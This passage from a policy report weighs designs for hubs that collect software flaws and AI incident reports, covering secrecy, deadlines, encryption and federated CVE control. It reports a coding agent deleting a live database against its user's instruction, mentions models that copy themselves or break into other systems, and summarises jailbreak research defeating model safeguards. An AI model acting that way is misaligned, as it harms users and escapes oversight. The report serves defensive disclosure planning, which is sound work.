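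A line like this can carry messages without storing them, so there is little to steal. Its weakness is that the caller has to admit a problem to a rival. A government whose developer had lost control of a model would reveal both the failure and how capable the model was.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

None of these channels is a clearinghouse for capabilities that developers discover in testing. O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed one after interviewing 66 experts. A dual-use capability can do good or serious harm, such as skill at finding software flaws. They modeled their scheme loosely on coordinated disclosure, with three roles:

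- *Finders* discover the capability. They may be developers, outside testers, government evaluators or independent researchers.
- A *coordinator*, preferably a government office, receives the reports, judges how serious they are and passes on the important ones.
- *Defenders* reduce the danger. They include government agencies, AI companies and others, such as DNA suppliers.

Defenders would belong to working groups, each covering one type of risk. Tentatively, CISA would lead the group on cyberattacks and the health department would lead the group on biological weapons. The coordinator would handle risks that no agency is responsible for, such as a model that copies itself to other computers.

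O'Brien and colleagues argue that a single coordinator would give researchers who don't know whom to tell an obvious place to go, put reports in a common format, and let each company deal with one office instead of many. Other parts of the US government already work this way, including the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. O'Brien and colleagues prefer a government office to a private ISAC because the information bears on national security and needs strong protection. But they concede that a private coordinator could start without a new law and might hire more easily.

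If ten developers reported directly to six working groups, they would need up to 60 relationships. A coordinator would reduce that to 16, one for each developer and working group. The saving is modest, and large developers can already call the agencies they need. The coordinator would help independent researchers more, since they have fewer contacts and less legal protection.

Congress has not created the office. The proposal also partly built on a 2023 executive order that required developers to report some test results, and Trump has since revoked it. In the paper's imagined cyberattack case, a developer discovers that its model can break into critical systems, and defenders have a year to fix them before a hostile country has a similar model. The Chinese model GLM 5.3 followed Claude Mythos Preview after only four months, so a coordinator would need to move about three times as fast as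 the example assumes.

### Weaknesses without a patch

Many weaknesses in AI models have no equivalent of a patch. A developer can train the model to refuse a certain request, add a filter or close the accounts of people who misuse it, but someone may find another wording that works. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. Safeguards were improving, though. Experts needed about 10 minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than 7 hours for a model released six months later.

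A company that runs an AI model on its own computers has an advantage over most software makers, because it can change the safeguards for every user at once without waiting for customers to install anything. If people have downloaded the weights, the company can't change their copies.

A hub's store of weaknesses can keep growing if some are never fixed. Suppose it receives 20 jailbreaks a week, and developers block 14 of them after four weeks on average but never reliably block the other 6. The hub would hold 14 × 4 = 56 jailbreaks waiting for a fix, plus 6 × 52 = 312 with no fix after one year and 624 after two. Little's law gives a stable figure for the jailbreaks with no fix only if something else removes them, such as developers withdrawing old models. If developers withdrew each model a year after someone reported the weakness, this group would stop growing at about 312. Jailbreaks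 that also work on the next model would stay longer.

One weakness can also affect several companies. O'Brien and colleagues cite a broad class of attacks on language models that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety found in 2023. The researchers developed the attacks on models that anyone could download, then tried them on commercial ones. One set worked on 66% of test requests to Google's PaLM 2, but on about 2% of those to Claude 2. Someone who finds such a weakness has a reason to report it through a hub, as Dan Kaminsky did with the DNS flaw. But the DNS vendors could agree on one repair, while each AI developer has to work out its own. The Forum's agreement also leaves out the Chinese companies that make several of the leading downloadable models.

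Fewer companies need to know about a jailbreak than about a flaw in a common software component, so a leak is less likely at first. If 40 vendors each have a 1% chance of leaking a flaw before it is patched, the chance of a leak is 33%. If six AI developers each have a 1% chance of leaking a jailbreak in a given year, the chance is 6% in the first year and takes almost seven years to reach 33%. But a leaked jailbreak does harm for longer if developers can't block it. For such jailbreaks, the risk from leakage is probably greater than for software flaws, even though leaks may be rarer.

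### Reports that can guide misuse

Knowing that a capability exists can help someone misuse it. A criminal who reads that a particular model can design dangerous viruses learns which model to use, and a spy learns which weights to steal. O'Brien and colleagues want finders to leave out the model's design, training data and training techniques, because these are commercially sensitive and a competitor might steal them. Readers would still learn about the capability, since the report would include a full account of the capability tests and their results.

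The defenders may need more than that. In the paper's example about biology, researchers get the dangerous behavior partly by training the tool further, and a government laboratory then confirms the finding by experiment. The laboratory could hardly do so without knowing the researchers' method, so the researchers would probably have to send it with the report or soon after. Proofs of concept create the same problem for software flaws, but a stolen copy of the biology method could help someone make a weapon.

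The working groups would also spread the reports widely. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the coordinator could send a report to a whole group at once, perhaps through a mailing list or something more secure. Their tentative group for biological weapons would have 17 members, including the offices that would join every group. If each member independently had a 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of a leak would be about 16%. An office that only needs to know that a risk exists shouldn't receive the evidence, and O'Brien and colleagues do say that some details need not go beyond the coordinator or the group's lead agency.

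### Ten reporters at most

Thousands of researchers report software flaws, but O'Brien and colleagues expected most early capability reports to come from 5 to 10 companies, which test their models about four times a year. If each company reported on six types of risk every time it tested, the coordinator would receive 120 to 240 reports a year from them. Counting reports from other sources, O'Brien and colleagues plan for 100 to 1,000 a year, with an office of 15 people and a budget of about $8 million. By comparison, Anthropic alone would report more than 7,000 software flaws a year at its recent pace.

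The danger of a flood is therefore smaller, at least for reports from developers. But each report is harder to judge, because there is no equivalent of the CVSS score. Some of the paper's interviewees complained that a test built for one company's model often can't easily be used on another's. If two companies report that their models "could help" a novice make a weapon, the coordinator may be unable to tell which is more dangerous. The paper suggests adapting SSVC, but users would still have to agree on what counts as serious. Ranking mistakes would also matter more, because a coordinator that overlooks one such report could miss a catastrophe.

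Depending on so few reporters makes capture more likely. A hub with six contributors could lose a sixth of its reports or more if one stopped reporting, and CISA's automated feed proved fragile because one contributor supplied most of its data. The hub's staff would have good reason not to offend any contributor, and they would also need the developers' help to understand the reports.

The same few people also move between the organizations involved. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its authors, Michael Chen, now works at the California office that receives incident reports. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI. They finished their work on the report before moving, and a government office can properly hire someone who understands AI. But an office that regularly exchanges staff with the companies that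 report to it may come to see incidents the way those companies do.

Having so few reporting companies also makes it hard to hide who filed a report. If California's first annual summary mentioned agents that had broken into another company's systems in the summer of 2026, many readers would guess who had built them. Companies know this, so promises of anonymity will probably do less to encourage AI companies to report than they do for banks in an ISAC with thousands of members.

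### One government in three roles

The US government buys AI models, regulates them and would receive the reports. O'Brien and colleagues mention that a version of GPT-4 was already being used for national security work in 2024. An agency that buys a model might want to keep a reported capability for itself, while a regulator might want to restrict the model. Both could be in the same department as the office that promised the developer confidentiality. The equities process covers software flaws, and there is no comparable public procedure for deciding whether an agency may exploit a capability that a developer reports.

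The paper's candidates for coordinator show that these roles are hard to separate. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had experience receiving such reports, but it also enforces export controls. The AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is not a regulator, but it is part of the same department. In June 2026, Commerce used export controls against two Anthropic models after Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, although it isn't publicly known whether Amazon shared the jailbreak through the Forum. A company deciding whether to share a weakness with its competitors now has to consider that the government might shut down a company's product.

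The risk of capture seems greater for AI incidents than for software flaws. A bank that distrusts Gold Eagle can report a router's flaw to the manufacturer and get it fixed. A developer that finds a dangerous capability in its own model may need a government agency to protect the public, and it has no other agency to turn to if that one wants to use the capability.

### Which reports to keep secret

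It may be better to keep reports of some kinds of AI incident secret and publish others, depending on how many people can use a report to prevent harm and how much it would help someone trying to cause harm.

| Kind of report | Who can act on it | What publication could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful event | Everyone who uses similar systems | Often little, unless it involves an unfixed software flaw |
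| Dangerous capability | The developer, agencies and a few suppliers | Which model to misuse or steal |
| Jailbreak | Developers of affected models | The method itself |
| Misbehaving model | Developers, users and researchers | Usually little |
| Stolen weights | The developer, police and intelligence agencies | That defenders know of the theft |

O'Brien and colleagues' example of a biological design tool is a good case for secrecy. The tool can design harmful proteins that DNA suppliers' screening misses, because the screening looks for similarity to known pathogens. Only the tool's developer, the suppliers and some health and security agencies can do much about this. An early announcement would mostly help people trying to get a dangerous order past the suppliers, so the suppliers should have time to improve their screening first.

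An accident in July 2025 shows the value of publication. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of a project run by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, although he had told it not to change anything. Lemkin described this publicly, and Replit apologized and announced changes, including automatically separating test data from live data. Anyone who let an agent work on live data could learn from his account, and it gave attackers almost nothing they could use. A confidential report to a hub would have reached far fewer of those people.

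Some incidents need both secrecy and disclosure. When an AI agent breaks into a company through an unknown software flaw, the flaw should stay secret until the software's maker has a patch, but other AI developers need to know quickly that the agent escaped and which kind of barrier failed. The agent's developer may prefer to keep everything confidential, since the information that would help others is also embarrassing.

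## Designs that lower the risk, and what they cost

A company is more willing to report a flaw or an embarrassing incident if the hub can show that it keeps little information, lets few people read it and can't use it against the company. But each of these protections makes some of the hub's work harder. A hub can't find duplicates among reports it can't read, for example, and one that deletes its files may not be able to work out later who leaked them.

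### Storing less

A hub needs a full report, with its proof of concept, only until its staff have checked the flaw and passed it to the vendors. They could then delete the report and keep a pointer, which is a short record of the product, the vendor, the date and a contact for details. If a hub received 1,000 real flaws a week, passed each one on after 2 weeks, and each was fixed 10 weeks after it was reported, the hub would hold 2,000 full reports and 8,000 pointers at any time instead of 10,000 full reports.

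A pointer to the affected software can still help a thief find the flaw. Chainguard found the PHP flaw in one night after hearing that something was coming in PHP. A pointer helps more when the software is small, because a thief has to search tens of millions of lines of code in Windows but might have to search only a few thousand in a small image library.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, has deliberately published pointers to the flaws it finds since July 2025. About a week after reporting a flaw, it names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025) explains that fixes often reach users late because one company writes the patch and another has to build it into a phone or computer. The notices let the second company know that a patch is on its way. Willis denied that they would help attackers, since they contain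 no technical details. Schneier (2025) had mixed feelings about the policy in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*. The PHP leak makes Willis's denial harder to accept.

The results provide little evidence about whether the notices sped anything up. By March 2026, Google Project Zero had listed fix times for 37 of the flaws it reported in 2025, but for 19 of them it didn't know when the first user's device received the fix. Twelve of the 18 known dates were for Windows, which Microsoft updates itself, so the trial produced the least data about the products it was meant to help.

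Anthropic's *About this dashboard* describes a public ledger that shows only a date and a hash, or fingerprint, of each finding until the company tells the maintainer. Even the product's name is hidden. Anthropic computes the hash from the description of the flaw, its location in the code and the steps to reproduce it. Once the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the details, and anyone can check that they match the hash. A thief who copied the ledger would learn nothing useful about the unpublished flaws.

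But hashes can't replace a hub's reports, because two finders who describe the same flaw differently produce different hashes. The hub could hash only the file and function names, which would match, but then anyone could hash every function in a popular project and look for matches, as a commenter did with the certificate keys in the Go update. Duplicates are hard to spot even with the full text of the reports. In November 2026 Anthropic lowered three of its published totals after finding that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of its other findings.

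Deleting reports once a flaw is fixed would have protected little in Mozilla's case, because the intruder gained almost nothing from the 43 serious flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Deletion matters more where users are slow to install patches. But staff need old reports to recognize duplicates, and investigators need them after a theft, as Microsoft did when it compared its database with later attacks. A reasonable compromise is to delete the proof of concept and keep the description and the access records. Neither Treasury nor CISA appears to have published a deletion schedule for Gold Eagle.

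### Publication deadlines

A publication deadline limits how long a flaw can stay in the store. A hub that receives 1,000 flaws a week and publishes everything after 45 days never holds more than about 6,400 unpublished flaws, compared with about 12,900 at 90 days. A deadline also stops a slow vendor or an interested agency from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely. But if the deadline passes before a fix exists, any attacker can read about the flaw.

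In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish reported flaws after 45 days, whether or not the vendors had a patch. A mailing-list editor named Cooper said in *Government Technology* that many people had believed until then that CERT/CC told only the vendors. Another reason for the rule, according to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, is that finders who saw no responsible publication often felt they had to publish the flaw themselves to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC thinks 45 days is already hard for a large organization to meet and that a shorter period wouldn't help.

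CERT/CC's documents give different starting points for the 45 days. The policy counts from the initial report, while *An Overview of the Coordination Process* counts from the first attempt to contact the vendor. The difference hardly matters if staff write to the vendor the next day. But if a report waits in a queue for 60 days, CERT/CC publishes 15 days before the vendor hears of the flaw under the first rule, and keeps the flaw secret for 105 days under the second. A hub with a backlog needs separate time limits for its staff and the vendor.

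Other organizations have chosen different disclosure periods. Google Project Zero (2019) allows 90 days, and VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows 120. Anthropic will shorten its 90-day period for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027.

| Who | Deadline | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Attacks, an unusually serious or trivial flaw, or a fix that requires changing a standard |
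| Project Zero | 90 days | If a fix comes first, publication follows 30 days after the fix |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | The vendor can publish an advisory sooner; VulnCheck may tell its customers before there is a fix |
| Anthropic, from 2027 | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw; 14 more days if a fix is close |

Vendors missed the 90-day deadline on 13 of Project Zero's 37 flaws, though five of those were Windows fixes that came at most five days late. Three of the slowest fixes, at 199 to 201 days, were for a driver in Google's own phones. Vendors fixed only five of the 37 flaws within 45 days. They would presumably have worked faster under a shorter deadline, because all twelve Windows fixes took between 75 and 103 days, which suggests that Microsoft plans around the 90-day limit.

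Volunteer maintainers can't speed up as easily. Each week, Anthropic has been reporting about 149 flaws to open-source projects and learning of about 23 patches. If that continued under the new deadlines, roughly 126 flaws a week would come due without a known patch, and Anthropic would have to publish them, grant extensions or break its own rule. It says it will agree on a sustainable pace with each project before sending large numbers of reports, which probably means reporting fewer flaws. In June 2026, VulnCheck counted ten Anthropic findings that were already past the 90-day deadline and still unpublished, and another 168 due within 30 days.

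The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that a researcher named Anand argues for much shorter deadlines because anyone who finds a flaw is probably no longer the only person who knows about it. This is plausible for easy flaws in popular code. But Mosk's data suggest that attackers hadn't yet found most of the flaws that firms disclosed after getting early access to Mythos Preview. A 30-day deadline would have revealed to attackers any that were still unfixed.

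### Faster patches

Automatic patching shortens the wait for a fix without publishing unfixed flaws. When its tools can produce a candidate patch, Anthropic sends it to maintainers, labels where it came from and offers to help finish it. Chainguard had built more than 2,000 patches by the time it launched Athena, but the first disclosures came more than three months later.

One would expect that delay if writing the code is a small part of the wait. Suppose a fix takes 10 weeks, with 2 spent writing the code and 8 spent reviewing, testing and coordinating with other vendors. A tool that writes the patch instantly cuts the wait to 8 weeks and the hub's store of unfixed flaws by a fifth. Cutting review time would save more, but a maintainer who accepts patches unread may leave the flaw only partly fixed. Human-written patches can be incomplete too, as when attackers got past Microsoft's SharePoint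 patches in 2025.

### Limiting who can read

#### Encryption

A finder can encrypt a report with the vendor's public key, so that only the vendor's private key can decrypt it. The hub can then deliver the report without being able to read it, and anyone who steals the report from the hub gets only encrypted text. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* reproduces one national rule that requires suppliers to publish a secure way to reach them, such as an encryption key or a protected web form.

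The hub also loses most of its usefulness, because it can't check, merge or rank reports it can't read. It can still act as a directory of vendors and their keys, but this works badly when a vendor has published no key or doesn't answer. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests that a finder who can't reach a vendor ask a coordinator to keep trying, or publish alone.

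#### Splitting the key

A hub that needs to read its reports can encrypt them and divide the key among several organizations. The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to do this in 1979. With three organizations, for example, the key can be the height of a straight line at zero on a graph, and each organization holds a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two can combine their points to draw the line and find the key, but one point alone reveals nothing because it fits every possible key.

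Suppose each of the three organizations has a 5% chance a year of having its share stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least the two shares needed to open the store is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7% a year. The hub also keeps working if one organization closes. Requiring all three shares would cut the theft risk to about 0.01%, but then the loss of any one organization would lock the store.

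ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, uses a similar arrangement for the key that secures the top of that system. Several trusted people must be present before anyone can use the key. This suits ICANN because it needs the key only a few times a year. A clearinghouse searches its reports for duplicates all day, so its store would be unlocked most of the time, and an intruder on the search machine could read the reports without any share of the key. Splitting the key would work better for older cases that staff rarely open. No vulnerability hub is publicly known to use a split key.

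#### Access case by case

VINCE lets everyone in a vendor's group open all of the vendor's cases by default. If 40 vendors each had to name two readers for a case instead of admitting a group of five, 80 people would see the report instead of 200. But cases would sometimes stall while both readers were away.

A daily limit and a record of who opened what would also help. If one account can open 20 reports a day, a thief using it would need 500 days to copy 10,000, and someone checking the records may notice the pattern much sooner. HackerOne traced its employee within days of a customer's complaint. The weak point is that the software that looks for duplicates has to read every report, so its account needs an exemption from the limit and becomes the best one to steal.

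Anthropic at first required partners in Project Glasswing to keep what they found with Mythos inside the program, so a partner that found a flaw in a shared component could have trouble warning others who used it. Quartz (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic let partners share findings, tools and code at their own discretion, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure practice. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* lists other security teams, regulators, maintainers and the press among those they may now tell.

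#### Marked copies

CERT/CC couldn't trace the leak of 2003 because dozens of vendors had identical reports. A hub can make each vendor's copy slightly different, for example by varying harmless numbers in the proof of concept. Six details with two versions each give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, enough for 40 vendors. If the code turns up online, the combination shows whose copy it was. Luigi Auriemma recognized his own data in the code that leaked from Microsoft's program in 2012, although he hadn't designed it as a marker.

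Marking each member's copy of a report discourages leaks by members who fear exposure, but it doesn't stop someone who has decided to leak. Two members can compare their copies and remove the differences, or an AI model can rewrite the whole report. A mark also shows only whose copy leaked, so a vendor that had been hacked could be blamed. Marks don't help against a leak like petecooper's forum post, which gave no technical details.

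### Several hubs

Hundreds of organizations already assign CVE numbers, under about seven "roots" that CISA and MITRE supervise. Government Executive (2026) reports that an ENISA official described a model in which bodies in Europe, Japan and perhaps other regions oversee the organizations near them. This model would lower the risk that one government's budget decisions stop the numbering, and it would create no new secrets to steal because the records are public.

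Luxembourg's response center, which runs the decentralized numbering system GCVE (2026), argues that information about a flaw already appears in different places at different times, and that matching records from many sources has become essential now that NIST no longer adds details to every flaw's record. Nick Leiserson, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek of the Institute for Security and Technology argue instead that CVE is valuable mainly because everyone uses the same number for a flaw. They point out that duplicates are harder to resolve when nobody has final authority.

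Opinion is similarly divided about overlapping databases. In runZero's *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management* (2026), Tod Beardsley, who used to work at CISA, considers the overlap useful. But the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that NIST and CISA wasted money by running two programs that added much the same data to CVE records. Redundancy helps only if one database can replace the other, and according to Just Security, the European database can't yet replace the American one because it has less standardized data and fewer users.

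Private hubs and Gold Eagle would face the same trade-offs with more at stake, since their reports are secret. More hubs mean more copies of each report, more people checking the same flaw and more chances for each hub to assume another is handling it. Dan Lorenc told Cybersecurity Dive that for every flaw there would be "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". A month after Gold Eagle's launch, nobody had published such a flowchart. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says only that the clearinghouse doesn't replace existing disclosure programs.

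A workable agreement could have the hubs exchange pointers instead of full reports, so that no hub has to copy another's store, and choose one hub to lead each case. With three finders, three hubs and 40 vendors, that takes 3 reports, 3 exchanges between pairs of hubs and 40 messages to vendors, or 46 contacts instead of 123. The agreement would also need a rule for ending an embargo early, since Chainguard and PHP's maintainers disagreed about this.

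#### The institute's plan for CVE

*CVE at a Crossroads* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, 2025) is the fullest proposal for sharing control of the CVE list. It would turn the list into a Global Vulnerability Catalog that keeps the existing numbers and records. The catalog would only identify flaws, while national or regional programs would add services such as the NVD's. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek later wrote the Institute for Security and Technology's much shorter response to NIST, which proposes the four structural changes.

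Several governments, companies and charities would fund the catalog, instead of CISA alone. A new governing body would include foreign governments and users of the records. The present CVE Board can only advise MITRE, and its full members have no fixed terms. The catalog would reject records that lack properly formatted data. Leiserson and colleagues suggest that software makers may be better placed than government analysts to supply that data.

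*CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the framework for better records that CISA released in September 2026, so the US government is already working on part of the problem. Sharing control of the CVE list is harder. Several funders have to agree on a budget, and any of them can wait for the others to pay. It is also unclear which governments would get seats. Including China would give a say to a country whose intelligence service runs a rival database, but excluding it would weaken the program's claim to be global. Shared control lowers the risk that the list stops or serves one government, but it doesn't help with unpublished flaws, which the list doesn't hold.

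### Separating the hub from other government work

#### A legal bar

A law could bar anyone who receives a report through a hub from using it for spying, attacks or regulation. This would make companies more willing to report. But intelligence agencies would lose a source of flaws, and a bank examiner might be unable to act on a report showing that a bank had ignored a serious flaw for a year.

Gold Eagle has no such bar of its own. Two weeks after the launch, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that the government had published no guidance on confidentiality, and advised companies to consider whether regulators might use their reports. An official told The Record that the 2015 information-sharing act makes the clearinghouse possible. That act limits government use, but it has lapsed twice. Treasury could write the same limits into an agreement with each participant so that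 they would survive another lapse, though they would be no easier to enforce than the act.

#### An outside operator

A university or nonprofit that runs the hub has no intelligence officers or bank examiners, and CERT/CC has built trust this way over decades. But the operator still depends on its funders. In 2025, the nonprofit MITRE came within hours of having to stop adding CVE records because its federal contract was about to expire. Having several funders would make the hub harder to close or pressure. A contract that lets the operator refuse an agency's request for reports would also help.

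#### Audits and published counts

An outside auditor can check whether a hub follows its own rules. Audits of CISA's automated feed found that participation had collapsed while the volume of data was rising. An auditor of a clearinghouse would be one more party with access to its secrets, though much of the audit requires only the access records and a small sample of reports.

The hub could also publish how many reports it received, fixed, declined and withheld, and how many it knows have leaked. Katie Moussouris urged Treasury to start measuring results immediately, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". The counts would give attackers almost no useful information. They would need checking, as Anthropic's downward corrections show. The hub also can't count leaks it hasn't noticed.

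Anthropic's ledger could be a model for checking how many flaws are withheld. Gold Eagle could publish a hash of every report when it arrived, and the finder could confirm that the hash was on the list. Gold Eagle would later have to publish the report or explain why it hadn't. A hash still unexplained after a year would show that someone was holding a flaw back, without revealing which one. No government hub is known to do this, and agencies with operations to protect would probably resist it.

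### Two flaws, three arrangements

The Internet Governance Project would rather have no federal clearinghouse. It argues that companies with good AI tools can find and fix flaws in their own systems, and that established disclosure practice can handle the rest. Whether this works better than a clearinghouse depends heavily on the flaw.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. It compares two flaws. The first is in a component that 40 vendors use, and three people have found it. The second, like the one in V8, has one finder and one vendor. Each vendor needs 6 weeks to write a fix. A central hub first takes 1 week to check a report. Three federated hubs take 2 weeks, because they also compare pointers and choose a lead. Finders who report directly contact vendors immediately, but identify only 30 of the 40. Each person or organization that knows about a flaw has a 0.1% chance of leaking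 it each week, or about 5% a year.

On average, a leak comes about halfway through the vendors' work, so it exposes each vendor's users for about 3 weeks. The ten vendors that nobody told learn of the flaw from the other vendors' patches, and their own users are exposed for 6 weeks. A vendor-week is one week of exposure for one vendor's users.

| Flaw and arrangement | Messages | Chance of a leak before the fix | Expected exposure in vendor-weeks |
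|---|---|---|---|
| 40 vendors, one central hub | 43 | 24% | 28 |
| 40 vendors, three federated hubs | 46 | 25% | 30 |
| 40 vendors, direct reports | 90 | 18% | 76 |
| 1 vendor, one central hub | 2 | 2.0% | 0.06 |
| 1 vendor, three federated hubs | 4 | 2.2% | 0.07 |
| 1 vendor, direct report | 1 | 1.2% | 0.04 |

In the first row, the three finders and the hub each know about the flaw for 7 weeks and the 40 vendors for 6, for a total of 268 weeks. The chance of a leak is 1 − 0.999²⁶⁸, or 24%, and a leak causes 40 × 3 = 120 vendor-weeks of exposure. Direct reporting has a lower chance of a leak only because fewer vendors know. If the finders could reach all 40, the expected exposure would be 27 vendor-weeks, about the same as with a hub. If they missed one vendor, it would rise to about 32, so the hub's advantage comes from its contact list.

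The central hub does slightly better than the federated ones in the table because the table covers one flaw at a time. It leaves out the chance that a thief copies a hub's whole store, which would be three times as large if one hub held everything. It also leaves out the chance that attackers find the flaw themselves during the extra week or two that a hub takes.

The risk of a leak for a single-vendor flaw depends most on how attractive the hub is to attackers. If the hub had a 1% chance of leaking each week, ten times anyone else's, that risk would rise from 2% to 8%, nearly seven times the risk of writing to the vendor directly. For the flaw that 40 vendors share, it would rise only from 24% to 28%, since most of that risk lies with the vendors. A hub could avoid most of the added risk by refusing single-vendor reports, giving the finder the vendor's address and stepping in only if the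 vendor doesn't reply.
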